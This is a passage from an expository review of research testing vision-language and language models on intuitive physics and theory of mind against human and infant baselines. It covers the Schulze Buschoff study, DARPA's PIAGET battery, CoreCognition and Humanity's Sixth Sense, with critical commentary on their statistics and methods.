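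Trott and colleagues gave their passages to 41 models with publicly available weights, most of them small. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible locations, so the models could not reason in writing. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model was correct on 74.5% of passages, below the human figure, and the average was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. These results show how much small models can learn from text, but they are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026, which are far larger and can reason before answering.

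Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested stronger models with games that require a player to use its understanding of an opponent, not just describe it. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. A simple strategy is to repeat whatever has worked before. A better strategy also tracks the employer's habits, and an even better one considers how the player's own choices will affect what the employer does next. People's choices best fitted this last strategy.

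GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated opponents, adjusting how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each one. But the conditions favoured the model, because people had three or four seconds for each choice and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 received a written record of them.

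Sohail's team also asked some of the older models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. All of them earned more, but not always because they predicted well. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were less accurate than coin tosses. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so part of the improvement may have come from switching more rather than from understanding the opponent better.

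False-belief tests for children are usually picture stories. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had done in Colombia, Canada and Germany, including illustrated stories about beliefs and emotions, and compared wrong answers as well as right ones. On the stories, the larger models' answers most resembled those of more able children, and the smallest models' answers resembled those of less able children, who were often younger. The models' mistakes therefore partly resembled children's, though this doesn't mean that models and children learn in the same order or for the same reasons.

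Still pictures leave out the movement from which infants infer goals. The published comparisons on BIB and AGENT mostly involve networks that researchers trained specifically for those videos between 2021 and 2023, so they show little about how a general-purpose model from 2026 would perform on these tests.

Researchers have begun to look inside language models to see how they handle written stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model. It found one group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer, so the model does more than recall a familiar plot. But this machinery is not specific to minds. A large part of it would work equally well for an outdated photograph, which was one of the study's comparisons.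 If you photograph a cat in a basket and then move the cat to a box, the photograph still shows the basket. The paper leaves open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs.

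## The three domains tested together in vision-language models

Most of the tests described so far cover one domain each. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, whose tower photographs and human baselines came up earlier, tested all three together. They took the domains from Lake and colleagues' article and asked whether anyone had yet built machines that think like people. They answered "No", or, more optimistically, "Not quite". They posted a first version of the study in November 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in January 2025.

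### Five experiments and five models

The researchers took pictures from five published experiments and treated each model like a participant, giving it one picture at a time with a question about it. They used the original participants' answers for four of the experiments, but recruited new people for the tower experiment because the original had so few participants.

The researchers tested three small open models, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They also tested two far larger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The Claude version dates from February 2024, three months after they submitted the paper. None of the models had extra training for the tasks.

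For each set of pictures, the researchers first asked easy control questions, such as the colour of the background or the number of objects, and then the questions from the original experiment. They measured the models' agreement with people mainly by R². R² can't be negative, so a model whose ratings go down when people's go up can still have a high R². In this table, the best model is therefore the one with the strongest positive relation to people's ratings.

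| Question | Pictures | People | Best model | Its R² | R² of the human average | R² of one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 100 | 107 | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 | 0.13 |
| How responsible is the dark block for the others staying up? | 42 | 41 | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 | 0.07 |
| Did ball B go through the gate, or miss? | 18 | 14 | Fuyu | 0.067 | 0.556 | 0.31 |
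| Would ball B have gone through without ball A? | 18 | 13 | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 | 0.49 |
| How tiring is this terrain for the astronaut? | 47 | 90 | Not named | 0.04 at most | Not reported | – |
| How much does the astronaut like this parcel? | 47 | 90 | Claude 3 | 0.110 | Not reported | – |
| Was Blue trying to help or hinder Red? | 24 | 50 | Otter | 0.038 | 0.858 | 0.74 |
| Would Red have succeeded without Blue? | 24 | 50 | Claude 3 | 0.032 | 0.688 | 0.47 |

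The researchers' human baseline uses the group average, which is a demanding standard for a model that gives only one set of answers. They don't report how well one person's answers predict another's, but this can be estimated. For the towers, one person's answers correlate with the group average at about 0.59 (√0.354). If two people depart from the average independently, their answers correlate at 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.35, and one person's answers account for about 0.13 of the variation in the other's (0.35²). The last column gives this estimate for each task.

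By this estimate, GPT-4V's agreement was about half that of an ordinary person on the towers and a little over a third on the responsibility question. On helping and hindering, the best model's agreement was about a twentieth of an ordinary person's. The stricter baseline therefore understates how well the models did in intuitive physics, but the gap in intuitive psychology is very large by either measure.

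### Towers of wooden blocks

The researchers drew 100 photographs at random from the 516 that Lerer's team had taken of real towers, and asked, "Will this block tower fall?" People were right 65.6% of the time. The researchers report the models' success as an odds ratio. GPT-4V's was 2.6, so its odds of predicting a fall were 2.6 times as high for unstable towers as for stable ones. If half the towers were unstable and each model predicted a fall half the time, GPT-4V would be correct about 62% of the time, and Claude 3, with an odds ratio of 2.0, about 59%.

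A model that was guessing would have a 2.8% chance of doing at least as well as GPT-4V and a 7.8% chance of doing at least as well as Claude 3. By the usual 5% standard, only GPT-4V did significantly better than chance. But the researchers tested five models, and if all five had been guessing, there would still have been a 13% chance that at least one did as well as GPT-4V (1 − 0.972^5). The results are therefore weak evidence that any of the models could judge a tower.

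The model's accuracy was not far below that of people or of PhysNet, which was trained specifically for the task. The model differed more from people in which towers it got wrong, since its answers accounted for only 6.6% of the variation in people's answers.

### Taking a block away

The first causal task uses the 42 computer-made pictures from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, each showing a stack of 6 to 19 blocks. The models had to say how many red blocks would fall off the table if the dark block weren't there. GPT-4V and Fuyu came closer to the correct number than a simple baseline. Their errors were close in size to people's, although GPT-4V differed significantly from the average person.

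The baseline, which always answers with half the number of blocks in the picture, may be easy to beat. If two blocks fall from a stack of ten, the baseline's answer of five is wrong by three, while a model that answers "one" for every picture is wrong by only one. If most stacks lose only a few blocks, a model could beat the baseline just by giving small numbers.

The researchers write in their introduction that GPT-4V and Claude 3 performed "robustly above chance" in two of the three domains. "Robustly" is too strong for GPT-4V, and their results don't support the claim for Claude 3, whose score on the towers was not statistically significant and which they don't list among the models that beat the baseline here.

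For the second question, the models rated from 0% to 100% how responsible the dark block was for the red ones staying on the table. Fuyu and Claude 3 answered 100 for every picture, and Otter and LLaMA-Adapter always answered 50. Only GPT-4V varied its ratings, and they were only weakly related to people's.

### Two balls and a gate

The second causal task comes from Gerstenberg and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment. The models saw 18 still pictures with arrows showing the paths of two balls, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement. One statement was about what happened, either that ball B went through the middle of the gate or that it completely missed. Fuyu had the best result, but the relation between its ratings and people's was uncertain enough that it might have been zero. Claude 3's ratings tended to go down when people's went up.

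The other statement was that B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. GPT-4V agreed completely every time, and LLaMA-Adapter gave no valid answers. Fuyu again did best, with an R² of 0.185, the highest on any of the tasks for a model whose answers went in the right direction.

Two findings give good reason not to take Fuyu's result as a sign of causal reasoning. When the researchers asked for the background colour of these pictures, Fuyu's answer was always "pink", although the background is white. They suspect that the word came from the question, which mentions a pink gate. When they removed the quotation marks around the letters A and B in the question about what would have happened, Fuyu's rating for some pictures switched from 0 to 100 or from 100 to 0. With only 18 pictures, a few such switches could change the result a lot.

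### The astronaut's parcels

In the first psychology task, an astronaut walks to a base across ground of different colours, some more tiring to cross than others, and can fetch or ignore parcels along the way. An observer can use the path to infer how tiring the astronaut finds each kind of ground and how much each parcel is worth to the astronaut, by reasoning about effort and reward as in inverse planning. The models rated both from 0 to 10 for pictures from three experiments by Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues.

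None of the models followed people's ratings of the terrain. Claude 3 did somewhat better on the parcels, with an R² of 0.110. The researchers compared the models with people's average ratings and gave no human baseline for these tests, so it is hard to say how far this score falls short of a person's.

In two examples from the study's supplement, GPT-4V gave the same ratings even though the astronaut behaved differently. In one picture, the astronaut passes a parcel on the left and then crosses another terrain to fetch one on the right. GPT-4V rated the astronaut's liking for the left parcel 2 and the right one 7, which makes sense. In the other picture, the astronaut goes into the left terrain and picks up the parcel there. GPT-4V again answered 2 and 7, but a model that used the astronaut's path should have changed its answer. The researchers chose these pictures as a good and a bad case,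 so the pair doesn't show how often this happened.

### Helping and hindering

The last task uses 24 pictures from an experiment by Sarah Wu and colleagues. A red agent has ten moves to reach a star, and a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder it. Otter, the best of the models, had an R² of only 0.038, and Claude 3's ratings leaned towards "help" where people's leaned towards "hinder". People agreed closely about what the blue agent was trying to do, so ambiguous pictures can't explain the models' failure.

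When the models were asked whether Red would have reached the star without Blue, their order changed. GPT-4V's and Claude 3's answers now correlated slightly positively with people's, while Otter's correlated negatively and much more strongly (R² = 0.161). A model that understood what Blue was doing should have been able to use that understanding to answer both questions. These reversals suggest that the small differences between the models mean very little.

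The researchers count this second question as psychology, but it is also counterfactual, and its answer depends on which routes the boxes block. A wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three domains.

### The easy questions

The control questions are perhaps the most useful part of the study, because they help separate failures to see the picture from failures to reason about it.

| Pictures | Easy question | Result |
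|---|---|---|
| Towers | Background colour | Nearly perfect |
| Towers | Colours of the blocks, from top to bottom | Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 did well |
| Stacks with a dark block | Number of blocks | The best model, Claude 3, was wrong by more than one on average |
| Two balls | Background colour | Mostly correct, except for Fuyu |
| Two balls | Direction of movement | Most models did poorly |
| Astronaut | Background colour | Worse than for the towers |
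| Astronaut | Number of parcels | Only GPT-4V did well |
| Help or hinder | Background colour | GPT-4V and Claude 3 were perfect |
| Help or hinder | Number of boxes (one to three) | GPT-4V and Claude 3 also made mistakes |

If a model can't distinguish two boxes from three, its answers about Blue's intentions don't show whether it understands helping, because it may have had no usable picture of the scene to reason about. The researchers accept this and attribute part of the models' poor performance to weak basic vision. This problem affects the psychology results most, since even the commercial models miscounted the boxes.

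Some of the controls are better than others. The background colour doesn't affect whether a tower will fall, so a model could name it and still not see how far each block sticks out. Asking which block overhangs the most would be more informative. Counting 19 stacked blocks is harder than it sounds. The researchers assumed that people would find the colour questions on the towers trivial, and they report no human scores for any of the controls.

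GPT-4V's failure on the astronaut task is more informative than most because the model could count the parcels, but its ratings still bore little relation to people's. However, counting parcels is easier than following a path across several terrains.

A wrong answer to an easy question can also come from the language model. Vision-language models have a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) describes a test of what information each part contains when models judge whether a scene is physically plausible. On some tasks, the encoder's output distinguished plausible scenes from implausible ones, but the language model often failed to use that information. A model might therefore encode where the blocks are and still give the wrong answer. The control questions can't show whether the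 encoder or the language model failed, because the researchers who asked them saw only the final answers.

### The same answer to every picture

Models surprisingly often gave the same rating to every item in a task. Four of the five did this for responsibility, GPT-4V for whether ball B would have gone through the gate, and Fuyu and LLaMA-Adapter for either the terrain or the parcels. LLaMA-Adapter also gave two as the number of boxes in every help-or-hinder picture.

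Each of these answers could be reasonable for a single picture. For example, a dark block at the bottom of a stack may well be fully responsible for the rest staying up. Only the whole set of pictures shows that the answer doesn't depend on the picture. An accuracy score can hide this, because a model that always predicts a fall is right about half the towers if half of them are unstable. Comparing the model's ratings with people's across pictures reveals the problem, because a rating that never changes can't rise and fall with theirs.

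The answer format may partly explain these results. For most questions, the models had to reply with a single number. The researchers allowed GPT-4V one token, Claude 3 three to six, and Fuyu eight, so these models had no room to write out any reasoning. But Otter and LLaMA-Adapter could use up to 512 tokens and also gave constant ratings, so the token limit can't be the whole explanation.

### How much the wording mattered

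The researchers tested how wording affected results in the first of the three astronaut experiments. They gave GPT-4V, a preview version of it and Fuyu either the original story or a plainer description of a figure moving across a grid of coloured squares. The models answered either with a number alone or after reasoning step by step. No wording or answer format worked best for every model.

GPT-4V agreed with people most closely about the parcels when it had the original story and could reason step by step. But under the same conditions, its ratings of the terrain ran opposite to people's. Fuyu repeated meaningless versions of the question when it had to reason. The larger models were less sensitive to small changes. Without the quotation marks, the preview version of GPT-4V changed its answer about the balls from 100 to 0 for one picture, while Claude 3's ratings stayed between 90 and 100.

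This makes it hard to treat any single figure in the study as a measure of what a model could do. The overall result is more secure, because no wording the researchers tried brought a model reliably close to people on both questions. However, they tried alternative wordings on only one of the five tasks, and the models had trouble with the pictures themselves in that task.

### Other limits of the study

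The still pictures and simple computer graphics may have put the models at a disadvantage. That can't fully explain their poor performance, because they barely beat guessing even on pictures of real towers.

Five models are too few to show what makes a model better at these tasks. The researchers note that Fuyu sometimes did as well as GPT-4V and ask whether size is the only thing that matters. The comparison is weak evidence on that question because when every model scores close to zero, luck can determine which comes first.

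A model might also have seen the pictures and answers in training. The researchers doubt this, first because the problems require reasoning and so a model couldn't have memorised the solutions. But a model can memorise the answer to a problem that would otherwise take reasoning. Their second reason is much better, because the answers were mostly in separate data files, which someone would have had to match to the pictures before a model could learn from them. The low scores are also reassuring, since memorised answers should have raised them.

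### What Lake and colleagues had asked for

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues write that, according to Lake and colleagues, intuitive theories "need to be expressed explicitly using the calculus of Bayesian inference" rather than learned from scratch by a method such as gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments to the network to reduce its errors.

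The 2016 article contains no such requirement. Lake and colleagues favoured Bayesian models and used them for many of their examples, but they took no position on where the abilities come from. They wrote that a game-playing network could benefit from knowledge of physics whether it held that knowledge "implicitly in a neural network or more explicitly in simulator". They also thought future networks might have intuitive physics and theory of mind, either because engineers built in more structure or the networks learned from related tasks.

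The remark about gradient descent has more basis. Lake and colleagues warned that building these abilities from scratch by gradient descent, in a network whose design stays fixed, "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". They were not sure it was realistic to hope that enough data and computing power would succeed, but thought the idea deserved further exploration. This doubt is about one way of acquiring the abilities and leaves open what form they should take.

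The difference affects how to interpret a high score. If Lake and colleagues had required explicit Bayesian theories, a neural network that passed all five tasks would be evidence against their proposal. But given what they wrote, such a network might have acquired the abilities they recommended. A low score is also inconclusive, because a model can fail by miscounting boxes. A later paper with the same lead author, *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), describes the proposal more accurately as a call for models that can reason about their physical and social surroundings and the causes at work in them.

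### No rerun on current models

The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of all five tasks on the leading models of 2026. Performance on IntPhys 2 has improved greatly since mid-2025, so the study's scores may no longer apply to current models.

The closest thing to a rerun covers only the towers. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on simulated towers and then gave it 100 of Lerer's photographs. Its best version judged about 60% of them correctly, still below the human average. Commercial models are much larger, so we can infer little about them from this result.

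*ViSTR-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, includes a task similar to the one with the dark block. Models watched 117 clips of real Jenga towers and predicted whether each tower would stay up after someone removed a block. Always giving the more common answer would be right 65.0% of the time. When GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, it scored 67.5%, only three clips more than always giving the common answer. It scored 46.2% when it couldn't.

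Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.2%, almost the same as the 35.0% a model would get by always giving the rarer answer. Like the older models, it may have given nearly the same answer whatever the picture showed. But this task requires a prediction about a filmed removal, whereas Zhou's requires people to imagine one. Li and colleagues also didn't test the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

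The original five tasks would be easy to rerun, because the researchers put the pictures, the human answers and their code on the software-sharing site GitHub. But newer models may have trained on the pictures and answers now that they are in one place, which weakens the researchers' best argument against memorisation. A convincing rerun would therefore need new pictures of the same kinds and new people to judge them.

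## Broader test batteries built on early human abilities

Other researchers started from the same studies of infants and children as Lake and colleagues but chose different lists of abilities and wrote far more questions than Schulze Buschoff's team. That team's five tasks left open whether a model that answers wrongly has misunderstood a scene or failed to see it properly, and the other researchers' results also bear on this question.

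### DARPA's exam for an artificial infant

DARPA's *Machine Common Sense*, the official description of a research programme planned in 2018, treats the lack of common sense as the main barrier between narrow AI applications and general ones. In the programme's concept paper, Gunning describes common sense as the background knowledge that lets people quickly answer questions like "can an elephant fit through the doorway?" The paper proposes two kinds of system. One would learn from experience, like a child. The other would learn by reading the web, like a research librarian, and would be tested on the general knowledge of an average adult.

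Gunning chose three of the six early domains for the childlike system: objects, agents and places. The places domain covers keeping track of one's location and navigating. Causal reasoning appears only in some of the milestones, such as expecting that an unseen object can cause a visible event.

The exam was a chart of milestones from birth to 18 months, each linked to published experiments. One experiment tested when babies aged two and a half months expect a hidden object to come into view, and another tested whether six-month-olds expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort. A third found that ten-month-olds infer how much an agent wants something from the effort it makes. Gunning advised readers to imagine "error bars" on both the ages and the way the chart groups the abilities. That was wise, because the milestone of telling whether an agent is helping or hindering rests on Hamlin's research,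 and the later study across 37 laboratories found no preference for helpers.

Gunning proposed testing each milestone at three levels. A system would first have to show surprise at the right events, as infants do. It would then have to learn the properties of a new object, agent or place, and finally solve a problem using what it knew.

### What the evaluators found

Two tests described earlier came out of this programme. Riochet's team designed *IntPhys* (2018) as the programme's first evaluation, and a DARPA grant supported Stojnić and colleagues' comparison of infants with machines. Moore, Oakes and colleagues built a larger battery, PIAGET, to find out why a system fails as well as how often (*Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

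Their test of object permanence varies three features of a scene. The object may be one the system could have trained on, a familiar shape in a new size, or a new shape. It may slide straight across the scene, slide towards or away from the viewer, or fly in from offscreen. It may behave normally, vanish, or appear from nowhere. This gives 27 combinations, and the evaluators made 50 versions of the set with different walls, floors and other details. They can compare scenes that differ in only one way. For example, if a system does well with familiar objects but badly with new ones that move identically, its difficulty is with new objects rather than with permanence in general.

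The design also lets researchers compare systems with people of different ages. Adults notice more readily when an object suddenly appears than when one vanishes, while infants do the opposite. A system that resembled infants should therefore make different errors from one that resembled adults.

In a related test, an object crosses the scene and may briefly disappear on the way. The systems judged ordinary scenes more accurately when nothing hid the object and when it moved in a straight line rather than an arc. They also all judged too many possible scenes impossible. This bias can make a system look good at detecting violations. A system that called a random 80% of scenes impossible would catch 80% of the impossible ones but accept only 20% of the possible ones, so it would be right half the time if both kinds were equally common. The evaluators therefore included scenes in which almost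 nothing happens, to measure how often each system still reports a violation.

Moore and colleagues were writing about methods and gave no scores for individual systems. DARPA does not appear to have published an overall result for the infant exam either. DARPA (2022) instead announced that robots trained only in simulation had become better at grasping objects, getting past obstacles and changing their gait. A robot could have these skills without expecting a hidden object to still exist. Moore's *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence* offered a "post-mortem" of the programme, but its published summary contains no figures.

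The battery is public, and the evaluators expected it to grow to about 40 tasks by 2024. Some of the newer tasks require the system to act, for instance by going to the correct side of a room after seeing a reward disappear behind one of two screens. Children can do well on tests that only require watching and badly on tests that require action. Two-year-olds who watch an object fall towards an obstacle often reach for it in the wrong place, as if it had passed through, though much younger infants look longer when an object does pass through an obstacle. A machine with the same mismatch would therefore not necessarily be less childlike.

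### CoreCognition

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models with 11 different prompts. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 concepts. They repeated each question with the answers in different positions so that favouring the first option would not raise a model's score.

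They arranged the concepts by Piaget's stages of development. The table shows the age at which each stage begins and the scores for humans and for OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study.

| Concept | Stage begins | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: where one object ends and another begins | Birth | 86% | 79% |
| Continuity: objects stay whole across space and time | Birth | 79% | 64% |
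| Permanence: hidden objects still exist | Birth | 88% | 57% |
| Spatiality: how things are laid out in space | Birth | 76% | 61% |
| Perceptual constancy: a distant object only looks smaller | Birth | 91% | 88% |
| Intuitive physics: how objects fall and move | About 7 years | 92% | 75% |
| Perspective: what someone else can see | About 7 years | 92% | 55% |
| Conservation: pouring water doesn't change its amount | About 7 years | 89% | 78% |
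| Hierarchy: all roses are flowers, but not the reverse | About 7 years | 72% | 75% |
| Intentionality: what someone wants | 11–12 years | 82% | 88% |
| Mechanical reasoning: how a device works | 11–12 years | 88% | 85% |
| Tool use: which object would do a job | 11–12 years | 92% | 98% |

Across all the questions, people averaged 87% and o1 averaged 75%. Li and colleagues concluded that models do well on abilities that develop late in people and badly on those that develop early. The table partly fits this conclusion. The model was furthest behind people on perspective and permanence, and it beat them on intentions and tools.

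The conclusion, however, depends heavily on the order of the concepts. Li and colleagues put understanding intentions in the last stage, though five-month-olds already seem to expect a person to keep reaching for the same toy. Moving intentionality to the top of the table would make the pattern much less clear, especially since o1 also did well on perceptual constancy. The researchers also made their questions harder than the ones psychologists give to children, and adults missed about a quarter of the questions on spatiality, so a model that fails such a question may still have the ability that infants show.

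Some of the published scores may be in the wrong columns. Of the 30 models listed individually, seven do well on perspective and very badly on intentions, the reverse of most others. One of them, QVQ-72B, scored 83% on perspective and 31% on intentions. Six of the seven were trained to reason before answering, yet the paper reports that such models do worse on perspective than their ordinary counterparts.

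### Do larger models do better?

For each concept, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 219 models against model size. The slope, which shows how much accuracy rises with size, was significantly lower for seven of the nine concepts from the two earlier stages than for the late concepts. The exceptions were hierarchy and perceptual constancy. On perspective, larger models did worse, which the researchers attributed to these models' greater tendency to answer from their own point of view.

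This is good evidence that building larger models of the same kind would not have closed the gap. It is weaker evidence about what models can learn. The open models had between 1 and 110 billion parameters, and developers have since changed much more than model size. The large improvement on IntPhys 2 since mid-2025 involved several of the same object principles.

Another result suggests that the scores understated what some models had learned. Most prompt changes, including promising a tip and asking for step-by-step thinking, made little difference, but a short description of the concept behind the question raised average accuracy by more than six percentage points. A model with no grasp of permanence would probably gain little from a definition of it, so some errors may have come from models not applying what they had learned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to give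 such hints in everyday use.

### Concept Hacking

A model could still score high on CoreCognition by using a shortcut. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the pictures in 45 of the questions to reverse the right answer, while keeping the question and all irrelevant details the same. They called this method Concept Hacking.

In one pair of pictures, a bridge runs out to sea and the question is whether it gets narrower. The bridge in the original picture is the same width all along and only looks narrower with distance, while the one in the altered picture actually tapers. A model that has learned that things in such pictures never really shrink will get the original right and the altered version wrong.

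| Original picture | Altered picture | Li and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the concept |
| Right | Wrong | The model used a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | The model lacks the concept and was right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the concept |

People did equally well on both versions. Most models did better than chance on both, but almost none did equally well on the two. One group of models scored below chance on the altered pictures, and another scored below chance on the originals. Larger models did not come closer to the human pattern. GPT-4o was among the models that relied on shortcuts. When shown the bridge that really tapers, it answered that converging lines create an illusion of decreasing width.

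The method resembles Ullman's changes to stories about false beliefs, with the advantage that people also took the altered test. But the test is small, with fewer than four pairs per concept on average. A model that guesses between two options gets both versions of a question right a quarter of the time, so one pair provides almost no evidence.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o understands perceptual constancy but doesn't see that the bridge's sides converge more sharply than distance can explain. Bridges that taper are rare, so anyone who couldn't see the picture clearly would do best to assume that the width is constant. Researchers could check by asking GPT-4o to compare the width of the bridge with something beside it, such as a row of identical lampposts.

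### Humanity's Sixth Sense

A newer battery tests judgements that people make at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 tasks based on 288 photographs and 234 videos. Models answer in their own words, so they cannot work backwards from a list of options. Another model, Claude Opus 5, compares each answer with a human-written one and counts it as correct only if it includes every required point.

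The researchers tried to exclude questions that test eyesight alone, so they dropped any question whose answer would become obvious if part of the picture were enlarged. They also required independent reviewers to agree unanimously on the answer. They kept only 15% of the 3,466 questions written. This selection favours people, because it removed questions on which human reviewers disagreed, but it also means that an ordinary adult should be able to answer the rest.

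| Domain | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: causes, earlier events and what comes next | What happens after someone switches a railway track? | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Space: hidden things, fit, reach and viewpoint | Would a vehicle fit between two parked cars? | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Mind: intentions, beliefs and social roles | Why did someone stop running after a bus? | 89.1% | 46.1% |
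| Context: patterns and the effects of a change | What number is on the hidden label in a series? | 89.2% | 55.6% |

Twenty people averaged 93.1% overall. They were unsure of 63 answers but got 86% of those right. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the best of 25 models in the paper. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon is first with 55.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two models are effectively tied. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than both and may do better.

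Questions about minds were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models. They averaged 24.4% on these and 34.1% on the rest. But three quarters of the questions about minds use video, compared with 37% of the others, and models scored an average of 7.3 points lower on video. If that difference were the same in every domain, it would explain about three points of the roughly ten-point gap. People also found the questions about minds relatively hard. GPT-6 Astra's weakness is not particularly social, since it scored 43 points below people on minds and 41 points below them on space.

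The right answers to questions about minds are also less certain. One question is who in a meeting is paying the least attention. GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera, but the official answer is a woman looking down, who might have been taking notes. Guo and colleagues treat these scores as measuring agreement with human judgement, not facts about the people shown.

The researchers removed the pictures and videos to find out how much a model could guess from the wording. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%. It passed 67 tasks at least once in three tries but only four every time. It mostly passed by picking one side of a two-way question and inventing a reason. In this run, the model was told not to guess if it lacked information, so a model that always guessed might score somewhat higher. Even so, the test clearly requires a model to use the picture.

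### Seeing and understanding

One question in Humanity's Sixth Sense shows horses harnessed to a plough and asks whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. GPT-6 Astra answered no because it judged the chains to be slack, but they are taut. Its physics was sound, since a slack chain carries no load, but the error still counts as a failure on a causal question.

Guo and colleagues looked for the main cause of 8,573 such failures by 24 models and sorted them into three families.

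| Family | Share of failures | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 53% | Misidentifying an object or person (20%); misjudging size or fit (12%); misreading which way something faces (12%); taking overlap in the picture for alignment in space (9%) |
| Inferring what is unseen | 41% | Missing the decisive cue (21%); misreading motion or sequence (8%); misjudging a hidden quantity (7%); misreading intention or feeling (4%) |
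| Reasoning | 5% | Misjudging a line of sight; taking the wrong viewpoint; drawing the wrong consequence |

On this analysis, models failed most theory-of-mind questions mainly because they missed cues (39% of failures) or misidentified people or objects (22%). Misread intentions or feelings accounted for only 23%. For example, when asked why a man in green wasn't crossing an empty road, GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, answered that he was accompanying a parade. He had stopped to photograph it, and the clue was the phone or camera in his hands.

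These percentages are uncertain, partly because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the official answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. GPT-6 Astra's answers also average only 40 tokens, so they often give little sign of what went wrong. The boundaries between the families are debatable too. Missing a visible phone is arguably a failure to see it, and counting missed cues as perception would raise perception's share to about 75%. Judging whether a car fits in a gap, or whether one object is really behind another, is arguably part of understanding space, and moving those causes out of perception would reduce its share to 32%.

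Experiments that change what a model can see are better evidence. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra up to 500 frames of each video instead of 10, its score on the videos rose by 17.9 points. They also ran four models in software that let the models inspect the material repeatedly, for instance by cropping and zooming. On a subset of 388 tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31% to 51%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59%. Accuracy on theory-of-mind questions rose from 32% to 49% across the four models, though the models themselves had not changed. Closer inspection may not explain the whole improvement, because the Claude models also wrote at least 12 times as much reasoning in this setting.

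Closer inspection barely reduced the number of failures caused by mistaking overlap for alignment, from 102 to 101. In one case, GPT-6 Astra said that a letter falling from a shop sign would land on a stop sign, because the two line up in the photograph. Enlarging the photograph doesn't show how far apart they are. People usually judge that distance from what they know about streets and the sizes of things, so it is hard to say whether the model lacks perception or physical understanding.

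The distinction may never be completely clear. People who wonder why a man has stopped know to check his hands and gaze. A model that doesn't look there may have missed the phone because it doesn't understand what matters to people.

*BabyVision* (2026) tests vision alone. As Guo and colleagues describe it, models fail at basic visual tasks that young children find effortless, even though the answers are visible in the picture. These failures call for the same caution as the miscounted boxes in Schulze Buschoff's study, and so do the strong models' relatively low visual scores on Humanity's First Exam. Control questions about the facts a task depends on, such as whether the chains are straight, would help too.

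Researchers can also test understanding without requiring vision. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues built INTUIT, a battery of short written stories about physical and social situations, and compared 147 people with four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. People generally did better, especially at inferring what objects are for and what agents intend. Poor vision can't explain that result, so these older models also had some difficulty with understanding. Running INTUIT on the models tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense would show how much of that difficulty remains.

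For now, it is safer to read the scores in the table below as showing that a model fails questions about physical or social scenes than that it lacks intuitive physics or intuitive psychology. The scores also can't be ranked against one another, because CoreCognition is multiple-choice and Humanity's Sixth Sense is not.

| Battery | Domains | Stimuli | Human baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
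| PIAGET (DARPA) | Objects, agents, places | Computer-made videos and rooms to explore | Published experiments with infants | No overall score |
| CoreCognition | 12 concepts, from object boundaries to tool use | Pictures and videos with a choice of answers | 87% | 75% (o1, 2025) |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Time, space, mind, context | Photographs and videos with open questions | 93.1% | 55.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026); 59.3% on a subset with tools (GPT-6 Astra) |
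| INTUIT | Physical and social reasoning | Written stories | 147 people | Generally below people |

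## Whether the abilities can be learned or must be built in

Lake and colleagues took no position on whether infants are born with their understanding of objects and agents. Engineers can't avoid the question so easily, because a machine starts with whatever its designers give it.

### What the designer supplies

Lake and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could find these abilities because it adjusts the strengths of a network's connections but not its layout. Evolution could also change the brain's layout, by trying many variations over millions of years, whereas a researcher had to think of any new layout for a neural network. Lake and colleagues suggested that engineers could instead build in infant-like representations, or give the network strong biases towards learning them.

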